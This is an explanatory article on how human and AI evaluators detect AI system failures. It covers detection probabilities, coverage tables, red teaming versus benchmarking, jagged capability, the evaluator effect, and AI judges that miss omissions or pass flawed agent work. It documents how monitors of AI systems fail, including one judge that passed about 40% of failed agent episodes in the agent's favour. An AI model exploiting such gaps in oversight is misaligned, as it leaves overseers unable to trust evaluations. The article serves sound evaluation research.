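# How evaluators and panels cover the uneven and interacting failures of AI systems

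## What does it mean for an evaluator to cover a system's failures?

Evaluating an AI system means examining what it does to learn where it works and where it fails. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, hospitals and companies evaluate products before buying them, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own evaluations. Every evaluator finds some of a system's failures and misses others. A pharmacist who reviews a medical chatbot will probably notice a dangerous dose, but may be unable to tell that the Portuguese version of the answer dropped the word "not". Organisations often respond by putting several evaluators on a panel, which helps only to the extent that the members find different failures. Usability researchers and software testers were already measuring how much inspectors miss in ordinary programs by the early 1990s, so some of the evidence on these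 questions predates the AI systems it now applies to.

### Failure modes, evaluators and coverage

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong. The term comes from reliability engineering. Since the 1950s, engineers have recorded how each part of military and aerospace equipment can fail, how serious the result would be and how likely someone is to notice. In an AI system, a failure mode might be omitting a warning or misreading the output of a software tool. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, lists fifteen, from fabricated facts to AI agents that retry a task forever. Evaluators choose how finely to divide such a list. One may write "dose error" where another separates overdoses from underdoses, and any percentage computed from the list will depend on that choice.

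An evaluator is a person, team, AI model or automated check that examines a system and reports its failures. An AI judge is an AI model that grades another system's output against stated criteria. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates evaluators, which examine the system's output, from annotators, who label a set of test questions with the right answers before the system has answered any of them.

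Detection probability is the chance that a given evaluator reports a given failure when it is present. Medical researchers call this sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall. A false alarm is a report of a failure where there is none. A detection probability means little unless false alarms are also reported, because any evaluator can reach 100% by flagging everything. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI judges look for medical chatbot answers that left out information a patient needs to stay safe. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini working from a checklist for each question, caught practically every incomplete answer in a set of 540. But only 34% of its flags were correct, which is no better than flagging every answer, since 34% of the answers in the set were incomplete.

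Coverage is the share of a system's failure modes that an evaluator or panel detects, sometimes weighted by severity. Red teamers, who deliberately try to make systems fail, often use the word more loosely. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, they use it to mean a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". A team can examine every part of that surface and still miss most of the failures there, so a long list of topics examined is weak evidence of coverage in the stricter sense.

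### The detection table

A table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each failure mode shows these quantities together. The layout comes from usability research. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) had several groups, including 19 usability specialists, inspect the transcript of a telephone banking dialogue that contained 16 problems. *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation* later showed the specialists' results as a grid, with a black square for each problem a specialist found.

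The table below shows the same thing for an invented case, with probabilities instead of black squares. A hospital runs a medical assistant that answers patients in several languages, and four evaluators are available to review its answers. The assistant has four equally serious failure modes.

| Evaluator | Dose error | Missing emergency instruction | Mistranslation | Dose error caused by a mistranslated unit | Average coverage |
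|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| General physician | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Translator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Bilingual clinician | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

Each entry is a detection probability. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the entries in a row and *w*₁ to *w*₄ are severity weights that add up to one, the evaluator's expected coverage is

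*C* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄.

With equal weights, coverage is the average in the last column. The pharmacist's 0.35 means that over many reviews the pharmacist finds 1.4 of the four failure modes on average. The ranking depends on the weights. If the hospital counts a plain dose error as three times as important as each of the other failures, the pharmacist's coverage rises to 0.53, the bilingual clinician's falls to 0.48, and the pharmacist becomes the best single evaluator.

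All four rows are uneven because each evaluator does well in one column and badly in another that a hospital manager might have thought just as easy. The pharmacist scores zero for mistranslation because they cannot read the translated answer, so taking more care or more time would not help. The bilingual clinician can read it and knows some medicine, but knows less about dosing than the pharmacist and less about language than the translator. Each of the four columns has a different leader, so the evaluator with the best average leads in only one. A hospital choosing a panel would need to look at the columns as well as the averages.

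Real evaluators also notice some faults much more often than others, sometimes even within one short sentence. Of the 19 specialists who evaluated the banking dialogue, 63% noticed that a one-sentence error message was imprecise, and 11% noticed that it gave the caller no idea how to solve the problem. Weaker evaluators also found some problems that stronger ones missed. Nielsen points out that people who found few problems overall spotted some of the hardest ones.

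AI judges show the same weakness more strongly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight designs of AI judge on clinical notes like those written by AI scribes, software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. They paired each flawed note with a version without the flaw and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A hospital that tested its judge only on invented or altered facts could reasonably trust it without learning that it often misses omissions.

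The fourth column of the invented table holds an interacting failure, one that appears only when several conditions or faults occur together. Suppose the assistant works out a correct dose of 5 millilitres and the translation turns it into 5 teaspoons, about five times as much. The pharmacist checks the English draft, where the dose is right. The translator reads a fluent sentence with an ordinary household measure and may not know that the amount is dangerous. The pharmacist catches nine in ten plain dose errors and the translator nine in ten mistranslations, yet their catch rates for this failure are 0.2 and 0.3. Those rates can't be worked out from the first three columns. Systems built from several AI agents can fail in the same way. Badagi and colleagues describe how an agent that plans, another that retrieves documents and another that writes the answer can each pass their own tests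 and still produce something unsafe together.

### Agreement and accuracy

Evaluation reports often give a figure for how well evaluators agree. This figure does not measure how many failures the evaluators catch, though readers easily mistake it for that. The pharmacist and the general physician both have a zero under mistranslation. If they reviewed a hundred answers whose only fault was mistranslation, and raised no false alarms, they would agree on every answer because both would pass all hundred.

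An evaluator can agree with an expert that an answer is flawed and still miss the flaw the expert found. When an AI judge and a clinician both called a chatbot answer incomplete, DeLucia and colleagues found that the omissions they identified fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician noted the lack of a warning against weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge noted the lack of any mention of conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. This counts as a success for the judge if a study compares only verdicts, but as a miss in a table of which failures each evaluator detected. The judge may also have found a real omission that the clinician overlooked, in which case a panel that includes both would cover more failures than either does alone.

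Average accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading because it doesn't show whether a judge catches the failures. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, constructed an example with 100 clinical notes, five of them unsafe because they had lost an instruction to seek emergency care. One judge passes every note. Another flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Both are right about 95 notes, so a hospital that compared them on accuracy would see no difference, even though the first judge's detection probability is zero and the second's is 100%.

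Accuracy can hide missed failures when failures are rare. In a companion example, a judge reviewing 100 notes misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms, so its accuracy is 90%. It caught 45 unsafe notes if there were 50, but none if there were only five. Severe failures are often rare in systems that developers have already tested, so accuracy is least informative when a hospital or regulator most needs to know what an evaluator catches. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the counts of missed failures and false alarms separately for each criterion.

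### Discovery and grading

Some evaluators do discovery, which means looking for failures that nobody has listed yet. Its main forms are red teaming and open review, in which an expert reads a system's output without a fixed checklist. Other evaluators do grading. They measure how often a system fails in ways already listed, using a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a fixed scoring method).

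The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the main advantage of red teams over benchmarks is adaptability, because red teams can design inputs for the particular system they are testing. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when the team had limited access or time. One of the eight lessons in Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". Anthropic has built separate tools for the two jobs. Its automated auditor Petri explores a model's behaviour to find new problems, while Bloom measures how often a behaviour specified by a researcher occurs and how severe it is.

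Grading produces numbers that a team can compare across versions of a system, but it cannot add a column to the detection table. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a scribe whose note omits that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. If the rubric has no item for follow-up instructions, a judge that applies it perfectly will pass the note. Someone has to discover the omission before anyone can write the item. Adding the item may still not be enough, because AI judges detect missing facts poorly even when told to check for completeness.

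A clean result from grading is also weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a benchmark of 520 prompts. If an evaluator is comparing a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 with a safer model that does so once in 200, 520 harmless answers shift the odds almost fourteenfold towards the safer model. If the rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the worse model would pass all 520 prompts about 59% of the time and the better one about 77% of the time, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. The calculation treats the prompts as roughly independent trials. A skilled red team that draws out failures from unsafe models much more often than from safe ones can learn far more from each attempt.

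### The missing columns and the unknown entries

The invented table is complete because its author decided what was in it. Real evaluators have neither the full list of columns nor the true entries.

Nielsen's banking study illustrates the missing columns. The dialogue was eleven statements long. Nielsen, an expert on the method, listed its problems, then added six more after reading what the other evaluators had found, for a total of sixteen. Nobody knows whether everyone missed a seventeenth. Listing failures is much harder for an AI system that accepts any text as input. Badagi and colleagues argue that nobody can list them in advance, because the system's behaviour depends on inputs that its designers never anticipated.

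A missing column makes the table incomplete and also distorts the evaluators' average coverage. If the hospital had never thought of mistranslated units, its table would have three columns, and the pharmacist, the general physician and the translator would each average 0.4, which would make them look better than they are. The bilingual clinician's average would drop slightly, to 0.5, because that evaluator is good at catching mistranslated units. Interacting failures are easy to leave out because people usually list failures one component or one specialty at a time.

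The entries are uncertain because measuring a detection probability requires cases whose failures are already known. Expert answers are an unreliable source of that knowledge because they contain errors too. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 reference notes written by clinicians, from two public collections, against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A researcher who scored evaluators against those notes would mark some correct findings as false alarms. The team instead estimated detection by planting known failures, which was also difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete a fact completely from a note passed their checks. The other attempts often failed because the fact was still there in another sentence.

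An entry also depends on the evaluator's instructions and can change when they do. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which an AI judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors at first and 79.0% when only its instructions changed. This makes published failure rates uncertain too. Kaur stresses that such a rate depends on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. If 2% of a scribe's notes lack an emergency instruction and the reviewer catches half of them with no false alarms, the published rate will be 1%.

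## Why do results on some tasks say little about others?

Human abilities tend to be correlated, so an examiner who has watched a candidate solve hard problems can usually skip the easy ones. A person who can answer graduate physics questions, for example, can almost certainly read a clock. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers also rely on this. They can take basic perception, reasoning and communication for granted in any adult, so they focus on the specialist skills that set candidates apart.

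The same inference fails for AI systems. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article on Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reports two results that would be very odd in a person. In 2025, AI models scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, above the 81.2% that human experts scored. On a test of reading analog clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In early 2026, the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 of them recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

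Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, he added that "it's not always obvious which is which", meaning which tasks an AI system will do well and which it will fail.

Particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a lasting human advantage on ARC-AGI-2, a set of novel puzzles on which leading systems scored under 5% in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Evaluators therefore can't rely on last year's list of weak spots or infer this year's from a few impressive successes.

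### Gaps between the things a model knows

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) explains how a system can score well on average and still be a bad choice for many of its users. Tasks in the model lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct numerical answer, and the answers follow a Brownian motion, a random path on which the expected squared difference between two answers equals the distance between the tasks. Neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers, but the path is rough enough that a small change in the task can matter.

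The AI knows the correct answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random along the line. Between two known points it makes the best guess it can, by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average across the gap is a sixth of that length. The user sees the task but doesn't know how far it lies from anything the AI has learned.

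Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the walk over the long gaps. The gap they are crossing therefore averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The effect is stronger when the pylons are placed at random, because the gap containing a task is then, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

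A benchmark with one question per gap, regardless of length, misses this effect. On the bridge, it would show an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, while users would experience an average error of 6.8/6, or 1.13.

Whether that error is acceptable depends on the stakes. Gans sets the benefit of using the AI on a task at 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using. *q* is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. If *q* is 1, a hospital that trusts the benchmark figure of 0.83 will adopt the system and be worse off on average. If *q* is 1.2, the hospital will gain slightly on average, but it would do better without the AI on about half of its tasks, those in the middle 5 metres of each long gap. A system can therefore be good on average and still unreliable to use, even when the average is measured correctly.

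Larger models still have this problem. Gans treats scaling as an increase in the density of known points, which lowers the error everywhere but doesn't change how long the gaps are relative to each other. The table applies Gans's formulas to a 10-metre stretch of the bridge.

| Change to the AI | Error on a benchmark with one question per gap | Error that users experience |
|---|---|---|
| None (gaps of 2 and 8 metres) | 0.83 | 1.13 |
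| Twice as many known points (gaps of 1 and 4 metres) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| One known point added in the middle of the short gap | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| One known point added in the middle of the long gap | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Adding a single point in the long gap helps users almost as much as doubling the number of points everywhere, while adding it in the short gap hardly helps them. The benchmark score improves equally in both cases, so a developer trying to raise it has no reason to look for the long gap, and an evaluator who finds that gap supplies information the score leaves out.

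Gans chose the single line and the random path to keep the mathematics manageable. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real system.

### What users can learn from experience

Users can find some of the gaps by checking the AI's answers. In Gans's model, each check gives a noisy measurement of the error on one task and some information about tasks the user regards as similar, but none about tasks beyond a certain distance from the one checked. A hospital that has checked a hundred English discharge letters has learned something about the next English letter, but perhaps nothing about letters in Portuguese.

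This learning is slower when tasks can vary in more ways. Gans derives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty about the least understood task, assuming the user always checks the task they are least sure of. Under one common assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2), halving that limit takes roughly 2.5 times as many checks when tasks vary in one way, and roughly 20 times as many when they vary in ten ways. A team that accepts open-ended questions may never learn where its system works, while a clinic that uses one fixed template can.

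Cautious users also learn less, because they check only the tasks they already trust the AI to do. If a new version fixes a task they gave up on, they won't notice. Gans calls this an abstention trap. Gans assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, so users can safely keep trusting it on the same tasks as before. If an update did break something that used to work, users' old experience would lead them to trust the AI where it now fails, which is more dangerous than missing an improvement.

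### Uneven results in practice

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first released in 2023. The paper reports a field experiment on how access to AI affected the speed and quality of management consultants' work on realistic tasks. According to Gans's summary, AI substantially improved their performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. The experiment is too old to show where today's systems fail, but the drop in performance still matters because it means that people with professional experience of the work could not reliably tell when to ignore the AI.

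A more recent comparison, *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026), looks within a single task, reviewing a statistical analysis. It uses 72 projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. Each project fitted a model in which a hidden process, such as the spread of an infection, generates the observed data. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked their points, added others and published a combined list. Four AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each limited to 15 points, reviewed the same reports and code in April and May 2026.

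On average the agents found between 32% and 36% of the weaknesses on the human lists. Most of what they reported was not on those lists. In one project the code used the number of people currently infected to calculate how many lost their immunity, although the model required the number who had recovered. The program ran without an error message. All four agents found the mistake, which the human reviewers had missed.

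The agents missed different kinds of problems. People raised 271 points that all four agents missed. Of these, 156 concerned the interpretation of results or the quality of the argument, such as a conclusion that did not follow from the evidence, and 60 concerned figures, tables and notation. The agent with no special instructions regularly noticed when code loaded data in reverse chronological order, but only people caught charts with a reversed time axis. An instructor who had seen the agent catch the reversed data would probably not have thought to test it on reversed charts.

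Better instructions changed which problems an agent missed, but it still missed some. An agent with a checklist and course notes pointed out the lack of a comparison with a simpler model in about 13 of the 16 projects from 2021. The agent without them never raised this as a separate finding. But in another project, the agent without them was the only reviewer to notice that a supposedly new model had never been rebuilt, so the students had almost certainly run the old one twice. The differences in overall overlap between the four agents were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.36).

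The human lists were incomplete, so these overlap figures are not detection probabilities. Lee and colleagues confirmed some of the extra AI findings by reading the code, but they did not check them all, and some may be false alarms. An AI model also matched the findings between lists. When the team reviewed its matches, they judged 75% clearly correct and 7.4% incorrect. Student reviewers do not usually run each other's code, so part of the difference reflects how they spent their time rather than what they could see.

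Systems released later in 2026 are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for launching a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. None of these is close to the average for all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which was 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

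Broad categories hide some of this spread. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* lists OpenAI's rates for August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates span 26 percentage points, compared with 54 for the specific tasks. An evaluator who tests one or two tasks per category could happen to pick a task the AI does well and assume it does as well across the whole category.

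OpenAI's figures have two weaknesses as evidence. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes the company's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement since March. The rates also aren't adjusted for how hard each kind of task is for people, and serving code may be hard for them too. Difficulty is less likely to explain the gap between the rates for launching a training run and monitoring one, since a researcher who can do one can usually do the other.

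### Could a capability profile predict the failures?

Failures that look erratic from task to task may still follow from a few underlying abilities. If so, evaluators could measure those abilities once, predict where a system will fail and do far fewer direct checks. Prunty and colleagues compare this to high jumping. An athlete's 85% success rate is of little use without the height of the bar, but someone who knows the athlete can clear two metres can predict success at any lower height and failure at three metres. They also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to use safely than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan around predictable failures.

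To build such profiles, they had two AI models rate how much each of 19,535 benchmark questions required each of 18 abilities, such as planning or understanding other people's beliefs. They dropped two abilities that the raters disagreed on and merged the other 16 into eight, because hard questions tend to require several abilities at once. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on each ability by comparing its right and wrong answers with what the questions required.

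Results from six Google and OpenAI systems give some support to the opposing view. All six were strong on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak on planning and on reasoning about objects and actions. Performance differed much more between abilities than between systems. If this holds more widely, evaluators could apply much of what they learn about one system to the next.

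Predicting success on a particular task is harder because it depends on how abilities combine. Suppose a task needs two abilities, and the system exceeds the demand on one by 3 units and falls short on the other by 2. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the formulas give a 62% chance of success (with the model's baseline term at zero). If the weaker ability mostly decides the outcome, the chance is 21%. Prunty and colleagues adopted the second version because it best recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems. But the simulations followed the same rule as the analysis, so they could not show whether real tasks follow it. The team leaves that question to later work.

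The link to actual jobs is even looser, because Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees how important each ability is to their work, but not how much of it the work requires. The resulting scores rank systems and tasks against each other but are not probabilities of success. The team recommends using them to choose what to pilot and does not present them as a replacement for the pilot.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tested the underlying idea in a setting small enough to check every answer. Networks of about 40,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned a game with two rules, in which each board has a low, neutral or high total. A low or high total determines which rule applies to the next board, and a neutral total leaves the rule unchanged. The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. But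 on some specially constructed sequences of boards, their errors were as large as if they had applied the wrong rule.

Most of the failures were near a boundary between categories. In three training runs, the networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards, and 57, 289 and 87 of those had totals within one unit of a boundary. A tester who knew about the boundaries could have found most of the errors by checking 930 boards, about 4% of all those possible. A good profile should reduce testing in this way.

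The pattern did not explain every failure. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences on which the networks failed and traced 20 to a misread board and 3 to the way the networks carried information forward, but could not explain the other 19. Having the right total did not guarantee good predictions either. Networks given the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value misread 0, 0 and 2 boards in three runs, while those given the same totals as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. A profile that recorded only that both sets of networks had the right total would have missed that difference.

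These experiments also limit what Gans's model can explain. Both conditions used the same training data, so gaps in that data cannot account for the difference. Tsiokos used one type of game and three runs per condition, and no one has tested whether large AI systems behave the same way. For now, evaluators can use a profile or a known boundary to decide where to look first, but they still need to sample tasks where neither predicts trouble.

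## How much does a single evaluator miss?

In usability research, a problem is anything in an interface that is likely to confuse users or slow them down. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) ran four experiments in which people who were not usability specialists studied a design and wrote down every problem they noticed. The average participant found between a fifth and about half of the known problems, depending on the experiment.

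| Design | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, a Danish information service, shown as ten screen images | 37 computer science students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, an invented telephone directory described on one page | 77 readers of a computer magazine | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a savings institution's automated telephone line | 34 computer science students | 48 | 26% |
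| Transport, a bus company's automated telephone line | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

Nielsen and Molich suggest that the telephone lines were harder to evaluate because a spoken message is gone before anyone can study it. As in the banking study, some problems were much easier to notice than others. In Mantel, 95% of the evaluators saw that the system erased the telephone number the user had just typed. On the bus line, only 12% noticed that callers had to know the company's internal departments, when they knew the bus number instead.

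Among the students who evaluated both telephone lines, scores on one line accounted for only a third of the variation in scores on the other (*R*² = 0.33). Doing well on one system was therefore weak evidence that a student would do well on the other, even though the two systems were alike.

### The evaluator effect

Evaluators report different problems even when they watch real users in a usability test instead of inspecting a design and imagining what users will do. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions to analyse. Of the 93 problems the evaluators listed between them, 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on only one.

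Those two percentages imply that the average evaluator found between 49% and 57% of the 93 problems, depending on how many of the rest appeared on two lists and how many on three. The true share is probably lower, because the 93 exclude any problems that all four evaluators missed.

Evaluators miss severe problems less often than other problems, but they still miss some. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter report on the same experiment, found that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. Each evaluator also picked the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, and four of those eleven had each been missed by at least two evaluators.

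Evaluators of the same system often report different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed eleven studies of it in *The evaluator effect*. They measured agreement between any two evaluators as the number of problems both reported, divided by the number at least one reported. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. The effect appeared among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and even with a method that prescribes a strict procedure.

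An agreement figure can still give a rough idea of how much each evaluator detects. If two evaluators each find a share *p* of the problems, independently and with all problems equally hard, their expected agreement is

*A* = *p* / (2 − *p*).

Under this formula, 5% agreement means each evaluator finds about 10% of the problems, and 65% agreement means each finds about 79%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so evaluators find the same easy ones and the formula overestimates the share each evaluator finds.

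A later experiment shows the size of that error. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 experienced usability professionals analyse recorded sessions. Nine of them watched moderated sessions, and their average agreement was 31%, according to *Is What You See What You Get?* by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues. From that agreement, the formula estimates that each professional found 47% of the problems. On average, each actually reported 33% of the problems on the nine combined lists, and 50% of those that at least one of the nine considered critical or serious. The ten who watched unmoderated sessions averaged 32% and 40%.

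### Do two reports describe the same problem?

Agreement figures depend on which reports someone judges to match. Suppose two evaluators list ten problems each. A strict reader matches four pairs, so the evaluators share four of 16 distinct problems, an agreement of 25%. A more generous reader matches seven pairs from the same lists, so they share seven of 13, an agreement of 54%.

Good evidence supports this objection. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and match the resulting problems, first alone and then in teams. Ten specialists independently matched the same problems. Agreement was about 40%, and the effect was similar in size whoever did the matching. But the individuals, teams and specialists disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. The overall figure is therefore more reliable than any claim that only one evaluator found a particular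 problem.

Sauro and colleagues describe how much cleanup evaluators' lists can need before they can be compared. Four evaluators watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight on an airline's website and wrote down 119 issues. The team removed 18 repeats within the evaluators' own lists, merged 40 entries across lists, and cut 23 that were suggestions or observations. That left 38 problems, of which 47% appeared on one list and 18% on all four, almost the same proportions as in 1998. Average agreement between two evaluators was 41%, but would have been about 36% if the team had kept the suggestions.

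However, matching cannot explain most of the misses. Nielsen and Molich scored each report against a single master list, rather than comparing evaluators' lists with each other, and gave credit even for incomplete descriptions. Their evaluators still missed between half and four-fifths of the problems.

### Errors in AI-written text

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by dividing a text into sections and asking each evaluator only whether a section contains an error. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) did this with chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked the answers first, and an AI judge (OpenAI's GPT-5) checked them separately. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the first checkers had disagreed with each other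 or with the judge.

A single first checker caught 21% of the sections with errors when judged against the medical experts' rulings, and 20% against the fact-checkers' rulings. Most of the first checkers' flags were correct (87% and 75%, respectively). The AI judge caught 71% and 80% of the sections with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. These results overstate the judge's performance because its own flags helped decide which sections the experts reviewed. Fresh runs not used in that selection scored lower, though still far above a single person. The judge also passed 173 sections in which a medical expert found an error.

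The first checkers' answers would have been a poor standard for scoring the judge. They all agreed on an error in just six sections, and if only those errors had counted, 2% of the judge's flags would have been scored as correct.

The 20% figure could be too low, because most sections that everyone passed never reached the experts. It could also be too high, because the experts sometimes counted missing information and faulty references as errors, which the first checkers' instructions did not cover. The experts also read the earlier comments before making their final ruling, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time.

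Low overlap between evaluators does not always mean that they missed many errors. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels, with two workers per description. They measured overlap with the F1 score, which runs from 0 for no shared markings to 1 for identical ones. The score was between 0.28 and 0.34 when two marks only had to cover some of the same words, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the workers also had to name the same type of error.

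But many of those marks were wrong. Only 24% of the workers passed two simple attention checks, and when specialists from the hotel company reviewed 60 marked passages, they found no error in 32 of them. If about half of each worker's marks are false alarms, and different workers' false alarms rarely coincide, two workers who each caught every real error would still score only about 0.5. The hotel study is therefore better evidence of careless work than of how many errors a diligent annotator misses.

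### AI agents and their judges

Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, such as placing an order or changing a booking. Companies often have an AI judge read the record of what an agent did, because there are too many conversations for people to review. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared such a judge with human reviewers on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The reviewers read full transcripts of test conversations, including the agent's tool use.

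In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine recurring faults that reviewers confirmed (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 distinct defects that human review confirmed. The test conversations included many complicated orders by design, so ordinary customers would probably have produced more of the simple faults that the system can catch.

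These figures measure the gate, the pass-or-fail check at the end of the process, and are a poor guide to what the judge detected. In 125 of another set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of those notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step in which a customer confirms an order. The rubric's only headings were customer intent, personalisation and brand voice, and the judge put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the rubric and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Nobody checked all the notes against human review, so the judge's detection probability is unknown, but it was probably well above the gate's.

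Zhang and colleagues also had two annotators independently read 80 conversations, and the two gave the same verdict on 72 (90%). One flagged 15 conversations and the other nine, with eight in common. Of the eight disagreements, seven were real defects that one person had caught and the other had missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both annotators miss defects, but most of the misses were by the annotator who flagged nine conversations, who must have missed six or seven of the 15 defects the pair found.

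The largest of these comparisons is by Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. It covers 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In each episode an agent handles one customer's request and can change the company's database. Four evaluators scored every episode:

- a comparison of the final database with the correct one, which the benchmark supplies
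- an AI judge (GPT-4.1 mini) that read the conversation
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a simple rule that checked whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of episodes. Nearly all of its errors were in the agent's favour. Two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes, which Im weighted to represent the full set. In 39.9% of episodes, the judge passed work that the labellers thought had not handled the request correctly, and in only 1.8% it failed work they thought was correct.

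The annotators marked about 43% of episodes as failures on this question, so we can convert these error rates into detection probabilities and false alarm rates. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge that Im ran on the labelled sample.

| Evaluator | Failed requests it caught | Correct episodes it wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 84% | 20% |
| Rule about database changes | 50% | 3% |
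| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 13% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 100% | 74% |

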